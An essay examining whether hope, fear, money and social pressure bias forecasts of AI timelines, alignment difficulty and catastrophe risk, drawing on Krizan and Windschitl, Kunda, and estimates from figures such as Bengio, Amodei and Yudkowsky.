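# Desirability bias and motivated reasoning in forecasts of AI outcomes

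## What desirability bias is and how it could bend an AI forecast

Desirability bias, commonly called wishful thinking, is the tendency to give an event a higher probability because you would like it to happen, or a lower one because you would hate it. Psychologists have looked for it in voters, soccer fans, investment managers and people guessing at playing cards. People who argue about artificial intelligence now regularly accuse one another of it.

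Hardly anyone who puts a date on human-level AI, or a probability on an AI disaster, is indifferent to the answer, so it is easy to see why people suspect bias. Some of these forecasters build the technology for a living, some fear it, and a fair number do both. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, asked in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* how generally rational colleagues who share humanist values could disagree so strongly about the dangers. He attributed part of the disagreement to cognitive biases, including those on his own side. Psychology can help determine whether hopes and fears affect forecasts, and in which direction.

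Suppose two people read the same report in late November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The researchers find that publicly available models are rapidly getting better at the skills needed for AI research and development, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. One reader has a sister with motor neurone disease and hopes that AI will find a treatment in time. The other has a two-year-old and worries about the world she will grow up in. A pollster asks both for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparable this century. The first reader answers 2% and the second 25%. The report is real, but I made up the readers and their answers.

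The 23-point gap between the two readers may come from different knowledge rather than from hope and fear. Both read the same report, but the parent may have spent ten years reading about AI risk and the other reader ten minutes. Changing only what one reader wants is a better test of desirability bias than comparing the two. Suppose an ordinary drug, developed without AI, cures the first reader's sister. The reader knows exactly what she knew before about AI, but she no longer needs it so badly. If her estimate rises from 2% to 5%, those three points were desirability bias. If it stays at 2%, her hope, however strong, was not affecting it.

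### The causal claim and its neighbours

The psychologists Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, define the bias in just this way, as a causal influence of preferences on expectations about the future. Write I for the information a person has about an event X. The bias is then

(probability given to X with information I, when the person wants X) − (probability given to X with the same I, when the person does not care)

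and the hypothesis is that this difference is positive. For an unwanted event it should be negative. Krizan and Windschitl illustrate the design with two companies, A and B, competing for a contract. Everyone reads the same facts about both. Some participants learn that they will receive $1,000 if A wins, and a control group hears nothing about money. If the paid group rates A's chances higher, the money did it, either through the wish itself or through the good mood that the prospect of money brings on, which Krizan and Windschitl want experimenters to measure separately.

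The size of the bias also depends on whether people are asked for an outcome prediction, which is an either-or answer (A will win, or it won't), or a likelihood judgment, which is a probability or a degree of confidence. In the experiments Krizan and Windschitl collected, desirability strongly affected either-or guesses about chance events but had almost no effect on the probabilities people gave for them. AI forecasts are mostly likelihood judgments.

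Researchers can't randomly assign the circumstances that shape people's real hopes about AI, such as having a sick sister, so they can't run a clean experiment on those hopes. Critics usually have evidence of something that resembles desirability bias, and Krizan and Windschitl distinguish four such things from it.

Motivated reasoning is seeking, weighing or interpreting evidence to reach a conclusion one prefers. It can affect judgments about one's own character, blame, or the quality of an argument. Desirability bias is motivated reasoning about future events. An engineer who finds a critical paper unconvincing because it threatens her employer is engaged in motivated reasoning, but her probability of an AI disaster may not have changed. Krizan and Windschitl think the evidence for motivated reasoning in general is compelling, but they deny that it settles whether desirability bias affects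 forecasts.

Overoptimism means expecting better than the facts warrant, for whatever reason. A roulette player who believes that red is due is overoptimistic because he misunderstands chance. People underestimate their risk of a disease when they don't know its risk factors. AI forecasters also make mistakes for ordinary reasons like these. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had until recently put even odds on that happening before 2029. In November 2026 the whole group said it would probably happen in 2027, because a new METR estimate of the pace of progress had surprised them. Whichever date proves closer, the size of the error won't show whether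 the forecasters' wishes influenced them.

The preference–expectation link is a correlation between what people want and what they expect, whatever its cause. It is very well established. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, while 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. But expectations can also shape preferences, as when people warm to the candidate they expect to win. A third factor can also affect both. For example, a voter who learns that a candidate is thoughtful may like him more and rate his chances higher. With AI there is also a selection effect, meaning a pattern that arises because people with a certain view are more likely to enter a field, answer a survey or publish. Someone who already thinks AI is safe has one less reason to refuse a job building it. *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (Krizan and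 Windschitl, 2009) adds that controlling for how much people know is not enough, because the particular things they have learned can affect both their preferences and their expectations. Most surveys cannot rule this out.

### Outcomes that a forecaster can influence

The fourth neighbour is justified confidence about outcomes one can affect, and it causes the most trouble for AI forecasts. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of a runner who badly wants to win and therefore trains harder. The training makes her more likely to win, and she is right to say so. Her wish has raised her expectation without biasing it. Their review therefore includes only studies in which the forecasters had no real control over the result.

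AI developers don't meet that condition. They decide how much to spend on safety and when to release a system, and some of them lobby governments. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". He has put the existential risk from misaligned AI at 7% if governments find the will to coordinate and people invest heavily in safety work.

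Suppose a laboratory director accepts that 7% and thinks the risk is 30% if nobody makes the effort (the 30% is a made-up figure). If she gives the effort a 50% chance of happening, her overall estimate is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 30, or 18.5%. Now suppose she dreads a catastrophe enough to campaign for the effort, and believes her campaign raises that chance to 70%. Her estimate drops to 13.9%. Her desire to avoid the disaster has lowered her estimate by 4.6 points, which is justified if the campaign works as well as she thinks. But a person who very much wants to be able to prevent something may overrate her power to prevent it, and Krizan and Windschitl count this as desirability bias that works through perceived control.

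Some of the developers' optimism may therefore be legitimate, though it is hard for an outsider to say how much. Conditional questions help a little. A pollster could ask the director for the risk if the effort happens and the risk if it does not, and neither answer would depend on her faith in her own campaign. Lifland and colleagues do something similar when they forecast on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. How much optimism is legitimate also depends on how much the forecaster controls. One laboratory among several competitors controls only part of what happens. A forecaster with no role in AI controls practically nothing, so he can't justify his optimism by his own influence on the outcome, as the runner can.

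### How a wish gets into a judgment

Most later work on how desires affect beliefs starts from Kunda's (1990) *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, which distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and tend to work harder and consider more evidence. People with a directional goal want a particular answer. They search memory for beliefs and rules that would support it and accept it if they find enough, without noticing that a different goal would have led them to different memories. They feel objective throughout, and they need to, because on Kunda's account people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". They look for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and give up the conclusion if they can't build one.

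An earlier experiment by Kunda illustrates this process. She told participants that half of US marriages end in divorce, then described a person with six attributes, including "independent". Other participants read about someone with the six opposite attributes. Whichever list they read, people judged that the attributes they shared with the person described were the ones that protect a marriage. On average, they put their own chance of divorce at 20%. Krizan and Windschitl, who retell the study, avoid calling it direct proof. The low figure alone would not be proof, since some participants may have had good grounds for it. It is more telling that people could build a theory in their own favour from either list.

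Writing about AI offers readers plenty of material to justify the conclusion they prefer. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, defends the claim in its title but also describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". Hopeful and frightened readers can each quote it accurately in support of their view. Similarly, a METR estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues, who report that METR thought Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. A reader can choose whichever end she prefers and still be within the experts' range.

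Krizan and Windschitl divide forecasting into searching for evidence, evaluating it, and forming a response, and a wish could influence any of these steps. The reader with the sick sister might look up only the safety tests that models passed. She might accept a reassuring result at a glance but check the methods of an alarming one line by line, asking whether she can believe the first and whether she must believe the second. Or she might weigh all the evidence fairly, arrive at 5%, and say 2%.

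Wishes can also push expectations down. People lower their hopes to soften a possible disappointment, which psychologists call bracing for loss. In one study that Krizan and Windschitl describe, students short of money thought they were more likely to get an extra university bill than better-off students did. Worry can also make people pessimistic without their intending it, because people who keep picturing an event and the steps leading up to it come to think it more likely.

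### Three quantities, and who will check them

The disputes about AI depend on three estimates. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make an advanced AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A catastrophe estimate, usually called p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Someone who thinks alignment is hard and advanced AI is near will usually report a high p(doom), unless she expects people to stop developing it in time.

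These estimates differ in how soon events can prove the forecaster wrong, and that should affect how much her wishes can influence them. Someone who predicts tomorrow's stock market will soon learn the result, and the prospect of being publicly wrong and disappointed restrains wishful thinking, whereas someone who rates an argument as weak faces no such test. Krizan and Windschitl call such restraints verifiability constraints.

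Some timeline questions come close to the stock market case. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments). One question asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

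The same survey included a question about artificial general intelligence, defined as affordable AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Many of those forecasters will be retired by then. The question also resolves only when more than half of the panel agrees that such AI exists, so the resolution date itself depends on judgment.

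Forecasts of alignment difficulty are harder to test against outcomes. If engineers succeed, people can still argue over whether the problem was easy or the engineers were good. Estimates of catastrophe can hardly be tested at all. If a catastrophe happens, few people, if any, will be left to check the forecast. If the century passes without one, the reader who said 2% and the parent who said 25% can both claim that the result fits.

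Even the near-term evidence is ambiguous. METR had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but still found that much of the confidential evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have less evidence than METR did. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note that motivated reasoning seems especially common where information is ambiguous, and that rewards for accuracy can reduce it to a degree. But in the experiments Kunda reviewed, pressure to be accurate helped only when people felt it before they saw the evidence. A forecasting prize announced this week may therefore do little to reduce motivated reasoning in a researcher who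 has been reading about AI for ten years.

### Which way the numbers should move

A claim of bias is worth testing only if it implies a prediction. The table shows how each motive should shift each estimate from what the same person would say without that motive.

| Motive at work | Timeline | Alignment difficulty | Catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope for AI's benefits | nearer useful AI | easier | lower |
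| Fear, if people avoid painful beliefs | later AI | easier | lower |
| Fear, if dread works directly | nearer AI | harder | higher |

Wishful thinking can come from hope for benefits or from fear, when people avoid believing that a bad outcome is likely because the belief is painful. Economists explain it with anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress a person feels now from what she expects later, which gives her a reason to expect something better. Dread can also raise her estimate of a disaster's probability, either because she pictures it so often that it comes to seem likely or simply because it is so bad (a severity effect). Other unpleasant emotions may not do this. Krizan and Windschitl cite work in which fearful people overestimated their risks and angry people underestimated theirs, so a forecaster who is furious with the AI companies may not behave like one who is scared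 of their products.

You can't identify a forecaster's motive from a single estimate. A low estimate of catastrophe risk is consistent with hope or with a fear too painful to face, and a short timeline is consistent with hope or dread. Telling these motives apart requires at least two estimates from the same person and some idea of what she would have estimated without the motive, which nobody observes.

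The fear rows carry a further danger, and Bengio's own case shows it. The World Economic Forum (2026) describes his turn towards alarm as more emotional than intellectual, and reports that he was thinking about a grandchild who was then one year old. A critic could say that love for the child has inflated his estimate of the danger. Had Bengio stayed calm, the same critic could have said that he loved the child too much to face the danger. An explanation that covers both outcomes has no bearing on either. (Bengio also gives theoretical reasons for his worry, and those stand or fall whatever he feels about his grandchild.)

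His own complaint about the laboratories is more precise. He told Fortune (2026) that their leaders suffer from "motivated cognition", because people keep out thoughts that threaten their self-image. If he is right, people whose self-image depends on a laboratory doing good should give lower estimates of harm than they would without that stake, and their estimates should tend to rise once the stake is gone. Anyone who accuses the worried side of bias should make an equally definite prediction. If the alleged bias comes from fear, that means choosing between the second and third rows of the table before looking at anyone's estimates.

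## The view that hope and self-interest make AI look safer and closer

In 2019 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made much the same complaint as Bengio. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his book *Human Compatible*, he wrote that his colleagues had put a great deal of effort into "various forms of denial". He had heard or read dozens of arguments that he thought hardly worth refuting, such as that calculators beat us at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, or that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will.

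Russell was most surprised by a report from AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford, which described superhuman robots as probably impossible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had known all along there would never be a cure. The report gave no evidence, so he looked for a motive and suspected tribalism, an instinct to unite against what felt like attacks on the field. Readers can check for themselves whether the arguments are bad, but the motive is a guess, and Russell presents it as one.

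Proponents of this view also explain how a mild preference could produce a large error. A forecaster who wonders whether alignment will be easy has to frame the question, choose which reports to read, judge them, and remember them later. Studies of political arguments often find that people rate an argument roughly 8% to 16% better when they like its conclusion. If a 12% bias applied at all four steps, the errors would multiply to 1.12⁴, or 1.57, so odds that should be even would become 1.57 to 1, a probability of 61%. If the experts she trusts made the same four errors, the probability would rise to 71%. Nobody has measured such a chain in people thinking about AI, and the calculation assumes that every step errs in the same direction. Still, it shows why a forecaster who finds no gross bias in any single judgment can't be sure that her final estimate is sound.

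### Five motives for optimism

The best first-hand evidence about the influence of career and identity comes from Bengio. He read Russell's book before publication and understood the argument, but kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed. By August 2023 he expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

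If Bengio is typical, researchers' attachment to their field lowers their estimates of the chance of catastrophe and makes alignment look easier to them. It may also lengthen their timelines, because a danger a century away wouldn't require them to act now. But Bengio changed his mind in 2023, when his career still rested on neural networks. A few months of new evidence overcame whatever effect his attachment had on his forecasts.

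Outsiders mention money first as a motive. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They cite Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. A financial stake in AI should lower people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Unlike attachment to the field, it should also shorten their timelines, since shares in an AI company are worth more if powerful AI is coming soon. *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a review from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, declines to judge the book's technical claims but agrees with it about the psychology. The review adds the sunk cost effect, in which people who have spent billions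 keep going long after they should have stopped. A team in that position has a motive to think its own design is nearly safe, which could lead it to underestimate the difficulty of alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that greed explains less than cynics suppose. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe the cynical explanation. In it, an OpenAI researcher believes that OpenAI or Google will destroy the world whether or not she works there, so she may as well take the six- or seven-figure salary. This researcher has no desirability bias, because she expects the disaster.

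The third motive is the hope of cures and abundance, which should lead people to expect advanced AI sooner, see alignment as easier and give lower estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Bengio mentions Russell's estimate that human-level AI has a present value of 14 quadrillion dollars. Russell quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling critics that arguing against AI means arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell replies that nobody would be building AI if it had no benefits, and that there will be no benefits unless the risks are controlled.

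The benefits of AI can be a reason to accept its risks, but they are not evidence about how large those risks are. A patient who would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe in exchange for a cure is making a value judgment. The patient is biased only if wanting the cure makes them estimate the risk at 2% instead. A few people in the field no longer mind the outcome that others fear. The reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs replaced us, and someone who sincerely thinks it wouldn't be has little reason to deny that it could happen.

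The wish to survive is a weaker source of bias in AI forecasts than it first appears. Many studies have found that people think themselves less likely than their peers to get cancer, get divorced or crash a car. Some writers on AI risk expect the same optimism about an AI catastrophe, because it would kill the people who build AI too. But those studies compare a person with her peers, and extinction would kill the peers as well. The finding fits better with a laboratory that thinks its own system is safer than its rivals'. That belief would lower the laboratory's estimate of how hard its own system is to align without changing its estimate of the overall danger. Someone old or ill may also hope that AI arrives in time to save them, which should shorten their timelines. In a 2019 argument about timelines, one participant could think of nobody who reasoned that way. He said people afraid of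 dying mostly got interested in cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival.

The last motive, which doesn't depend on salary or status, is to avoid the pain of believing that one's work may be terribly destructive. Bengio thinks human nature leads people towards "brushing aside these thoughts or finding comfort in reassuring arguments". Like the other motives, this should lower estimates of catastrophe and make alignment look easier. But while hope makes AI look closer, this motive should make it look further away, because the easiest way to stop worrying about a machine is to believe that nobody will build it for a long time. So the theory firmly predicts lower risk estimates, but it predicts little about timelines unless one knows which motive is stronger in a given person.

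### Who gains from a short timeline

The charge that self-interest makes AI look closer therefore needs its own argument. A critic who moved in AI safety circles made one in 2019, calling short timelines a scam. By then, a survey had found that 73% of technology executives expected artificial general intelligence within ten years.

The critic argued that someone who wants a great deal of money has to promise a result worth that much, and promise it soon. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a simulated human brain within ten years, and his Human Brain Project later won €1.3 billion from the European Union, but no such brain arrived. Fear of a rival has the same effect, because a race is a reason to spend now. The critic also said that AI researchers had told the psychologist Gary Marcus, a sceptic of deep learning, to offer an alternative or stop complaining. Under that rule,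 nobody can attack one promise of AI without making another.

Much of the dispute that followed was about the word "scam", which implies deceit, while most of what the critic described was unconscious bias. The better reply was that many of the people with short timelines worked at nonprofits and had no product to sell. This is still true of some prominent forecasters, such as Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit.

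But nonprofits and universities have an incentive too, because a new technology that is both powerful and dangerous increases demand for their advice. Other incentives push forecasts later. Older researchers remembered the AI winters, periods when disappointed funders withdrew their money, and thought that long timelines made the field look respectable. A professor who says that human-level AI is remote but that today's narrower systems will transform industry gets most of the prestige without having to answer for the danger. I'm not sure anyone could work out the net direction of these pressures.

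One complaint from 2019 applies whichever way these biases add up. Some people with short timelines would not give their reasons in public, because explaining how the missing pieces fit together might help someone build advanced AI. That may be sensible, but it also protects their forecasts from criticism. As a compromise, one participant suggested that forecasters publish their forecasts and say roughly how much of each rests on reasons they won't share.

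Events since then have supported the executives more than the critic. Their ten-year forecast runs until 2029, but it looks much less foolish now than it did. One participant wrote six years later that she had been far too bearish about AI's practical impact, and that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right about the direction. Bengio's old estimate of decades to centuries was also too long. The executives may still have reasoned badly, believing something roughly true because it was good for business. But anyone who discounted their forecast because of their incentives would have ended up further from the truth.

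### Estimates from people with a stake

If interest lowers catastrophe estimates, people who run AI companies should give low ones. Several don't. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected estimates in September 2026, in the week when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered the responses of other laboratory staff. Some of the figures are:

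| Person | Position | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | chief executive, Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | founder of an AI company | about 20% |
| Evan Hubinger | alignment science lead, Anthropic | over 10% within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | founder, AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher | 99.99% |

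These people are estimating different things. Hubinger was talking about the death of all humans, and Amodei about something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Still, Hinton's and Amodei's ranges are nearly the same, though Hinton no longer works for an AI company and Amodei runs one. LeCun and Amodei both lead AI companies but their estimates are far apart, so the difference can't be that only one of them has an interest in AI.

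Someone who holds the hope-and-interest view can answer that the test is too crude, because Amodei's figure may be high and still be lower than it would be without his stake. He might say 60% if he worked in another industry. Yudkowsky and Soares make roughly this argument when they write that the chief executives are "lowballing the danger". They compare the executives to a contractor building his first bridge who admits to a 20% chance of problems because he can't deny all risk and doesn't want to alarm the client.

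Their claim that the figures are too low rests on the technical arguments in their book. If those arguments are right, the executives are wrong, and optimism bias is a plausible explanation of how clever people made the mistake. If the arguments fail, there may be no error for bias to explain. The accusation of bias can't support the technical case, because it depends on that case. This seems to me the main weakness in how people use the bias argument, and Russell's article has a milder form of it.

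Yudkowsky and Soares's second answer is that the speakers don't quite believe their own numbers. Before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would most likely end the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Yudkowsky and Soares hear no grief or horror in the remark, and guess that he was trying to sound visionary and unworried. They also suspect that in 2015 an executive could raise tens of millions of dollars from worried funders by talking about the end of the world. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a related charge from the left, that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while the executives get rich. On either account, self-interest produces high estimates as well as low ones, so it is hard to see what figure from an executive would count against the self-interest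 explanation.

Employees deny that the alarm is for show. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible". If he is right, the risk estimates that company staff give in public are too low, but the distortion is in what they report, not in what they believe. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's writers asked whether he and his colleagues would still do so after the company's then-planned stock-market flotation had raised billions. The question is fair, but a refusal would show only that he valued the money more than he had thought, not that he had underrated the risk.

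Following one person as they gain a stake in AI would be more informative than comparing different people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 and wrote down his views at the time. He had earlier put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%, then at about 10%, and on joining he still gave a double-digit probability that AI would destroy humanity's future. He listed his salary, his equity and an "echo-chamber-y" workplace among the things that might distort his judgment, and planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. He also thought he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the median person at the company, among both leaders and staff.

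The hope-and-interest view predicts that last observation, since the newcomer has had the least time to acquire a personal stake. A selection effect predicts it equally well, because Carlsmith had spent about seven years investigating the danger and most of his new colleagues had not. His estimate in a few years will be worth knowing, but it won't settle the matter. He rightly declined to promise that he would learn nothing from his colleagues, so if his estimate falls towards theirs, an outsider will have trouble telling whether he changed his mind because of their arguments or because of his job.

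The views of people who quit are no easier to interpret. Coxon and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, both spoke out after giving up their jobs, but Coxon seems to have resigned because he was already alarmed. People can also be alarmed without leaving. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

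Self-interest may show more clearly in how people respond to a risk estimate than in the estimate itself. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The low end of Amodei's range, 10%, is 10,000 times that. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people in the industry have become used to such odds, and this point doesn't depend on whether 10% is right. But people can get used to a risk without underestimating it, so this alone would not show desirability bias.

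They also observe that when parents now ask engineers why they are building something so dangerous, the engineers answer that otherwise China will build it first. Nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began. This fits motivated reasoning rather well, because if the engineers are reasoning as Kunda described, their reasons may change while their conclusion stays the same. But China's laboratories are much stronger rivals than they were in 2015, and a new reason can be a good one. The executives have also said things that don't fit well with a search for excuses. According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026), Altman agreed with Amodei in September 2026 on the "need to pace the frontier", although neither would lose his place in the race if a slowdown bound every company.

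## The view that dread and commitment make AI look more dangerous

Alarm about AI can be excessive even when it is sincere. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Sempere (2023) puts his own catastrophe estimate at around 10%, the low end of Amodei's range. He is bothered by the much higher figures, of 80% and up, that he has heard among people who worry about AI. At a social event he met someone who gave 96% by 2070, but whose confidence on ordinary test questions did not match how often they were right. He suspects that something goes wrong in how people reach such numbers, and he and other critics have suggested several causes: fear, clever reasoning that serves the fear, the approval of friends, a salary, and the wish to have a great task in life.

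In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor traces a century of warnings that technology was about to end civilisation. After the First World War people feared bombers and poison gas. Later they feared radioactive fallout, famine, exhausted mines, pollution, nuclear winter and a planet too hot to live on. He thinks most of these fears began with a sound argument about an extreme case. For example, enough radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. Writers then used looser assumptions to describe the disaster happening within a decade or two, and some thinkers came to believe it deeply, partly because of psychological pressures. After twenty or thirty years most people lost interest. Landau-Taylor thinks AI forecasters have moved from "possible" to "soon" in the same way, so on his account dread mainly shortens timelines.

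The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks. If one of those disasters had wiped us out, nobody would be here to list it, so the list could contain only false alarms. Some alarms also ended because people dealt with the problem. By Landau-Taylor's own account, most wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s. He also believes that AI forecasters, underneath their calculations, just have a feeling that it will be soon. But Kinniment and colleagues can test AI models directly, and they find that the models are improving fast. Nobody could test a cobalt bomb, because no country ever built one.

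### Fear and the arguments it recruits

A mother who often pictures AI killing her children may start to treat the strength of her dread as evidence of how likely this is. This should mainly raise her estimate of the probability of catastrophe. It may also shorten her timeline, because she pictures her children at their current age. It has no obvious effect on how hard she thinks alignment is, because picturing a disaster gives her no information about whether engineers could prevent it.

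The most elaborate account of this kind is *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025). Valentine has belonged since 2011 to the rationalist community, a loose movement devoted to clear thinking that worried about AI long before most people did. He suggests that some of its members have carried a terror since earliest childhood that they can't see directly, so they experience the world itself as horrifying. When they describe the horror and others agree that it is terrifying, it feels a little like being comforted, so they describe it again, more loudly. He compares the result to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise endlessly but never gets any higher. He accepts that AI poses a real problem and admits that his account is hard to disprove.

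Valentine proposed a test. If dread is making people predict advanced AI too early, they should keep having to push their dates back, and by January 2028 they should be saying that it will take a little longer but is still coming soon. This looked plausible when he wrote in mid-2025, because Kokotajlo had just lengthened his forecast by about a year, to even odds by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their dates earlier. The evidence so far is therefore against Valentine, though one group's dates over eighteen months prove little, and he himself called the test slow and noisy. A reader also pointed out that repeated delays would be little evidence of how dangerous the technology will be when it arrives.

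In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) argues that Yudkowsky, whose brother died at nineteen, was never writing about AI, only about death. But by Watkins's own account, Yudkowsky was at first ecstatic about superhuman intelligence, then thought it dangerous but possible to align, and only recently gave up hope. A constant fear of death can't explain these changes in his forecast. It would also have given him a strong motive to keep the first one, since he believed that a digital copy of a person could live for ever. Watkins says he can't tell whether AI will kill us all, so he has no estimate of his own to show that Yudkowsky's is too high.

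Fear could also bias forecasts through the arguments people make. One critic borrows from the science writer David Robson the idea that clever people use their intelligence to dismiss evidence against what they already feel. This is Kunda's directional goal, except that people reason toward a conclusion they fear instead of one they want. It should mainly affect estimates of alignment difficulty, where there is the most to argue about and the least chance of being proved wrong, and so raise the estimated probability of catastrophe.

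A dispute that Sempere describes shows how this might happen. Carlsmith had split the path to catastrophe into steps, given each a probability and multiplied them. This method tends to produce low answers, and Soares argued that this makes it biased. Sempere felt social pressure to accept the objection and discard the low answer, when he would rather have given each possibility some weight. To take made-up figures, suppose multiplying the steps gives 5%, a less structured judgment gives 60%, and you have no idea which method is more reliable. Weighting them equally gives 32.5%. Someone who is already frightened may find Soares's objection decisive and say 60%. But Soares may be right about the method, in which case 60% is the better answer even if fear led someone to it.

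### Friends, salaries and a cause

Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives, often come to think the risk is higher. He suspects that leading figures there treat short timelines and high risk as the rational view, so newcomers gain socially by finding the arguments persuasive. If he is right, belonging to that community should lead people to expect advanced AI sooner, think alignment is harder, and consider catastrophe more likely. Belonging to a group that mocks the risk should have the opposite effect.

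Newcomers to the Bay Area also hear more and better arguments than they did at home. A defender of high estimates told Sempere that the idea of machines killing everyone sounds so much like science fiction that most people need company to take it seriously, and that the pressure to dismiss it is stronger elsewhere. Pressure to conform can become harmful near this community. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* draws on interviews with ten people who were associated with groups on the community's edges, some of which did serious harm. But those groups were small and extreme, and their history doesn't show how an ordinary safety researcher arrives at an estimate of 20%.

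Careers give people a different motive to see AI as dangerous. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 letter in The Batch, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng lists ways to profit from fear of AI. Companies can use it to persuade governments to burden their competitors, and founders can impress investors with a technology powerful enough to destroy the world. Other businesses can charge developers for help complying with the resulting laws. Much of this concerns what people say for gain, which may differ from what they believe. But someone whose job exists because AI is dangerous may sincerely come to rate the danger higher.

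That motive has limits, though. A safety researcher needs alignment to be hard enough to justify her job, but a hopeless problem would be as bad for her career as an easy one. Short timelines attract funding now but also imply a short career, so the motive could push her forecast dates earlier or later. Job security may therefore explain why someone says 20% when the evidence supports 5%, but it doesn't explain 96% well. For most of its history, safety research was also an unlikely choice for anyone who mainly wanted money or fame.

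The motive may be clearer in how people take good news. A writer in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much AI safety work, notes that an optimistic discovery can hurt because it may mean that your projects mattered less than you thought and that your friends' whole worldview was wrong. The Batch's letter describes how such a commitment might build up. Ng has seen people make mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. He says the wish to stay consistent then keeps some of them going. On this account, people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe should rise more easily than they fall.

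The wish for consistency would hold LeCun to his public optimism just as firmly. It did not stop Bengio and Yudkowsky from abandoning hopeful views that each had held for years, and Kokotajlo has revised his dates both earlier and later. None of the three is a clean counterexample, because Ng is mostly describing what happens after people become alarmed. Settling the question would require yearly estimates from a few hundred worried people, compared with each year's good and bad news, and no one has published such a record.

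The sense of mission is the hardest of these motives to identify. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* (2026), the religion scholar Russell P. Johnson compares AI alarm to Christian beliefs about the end times. Some believers find these predictions reassuring because they side with the power that will cause the destruction. He notes that both kinds of prophecy are usually conditional: people will escape destruction in the end times if they keep the faith, and at least some of us will escape destruction by AI if engineers solve alignment.

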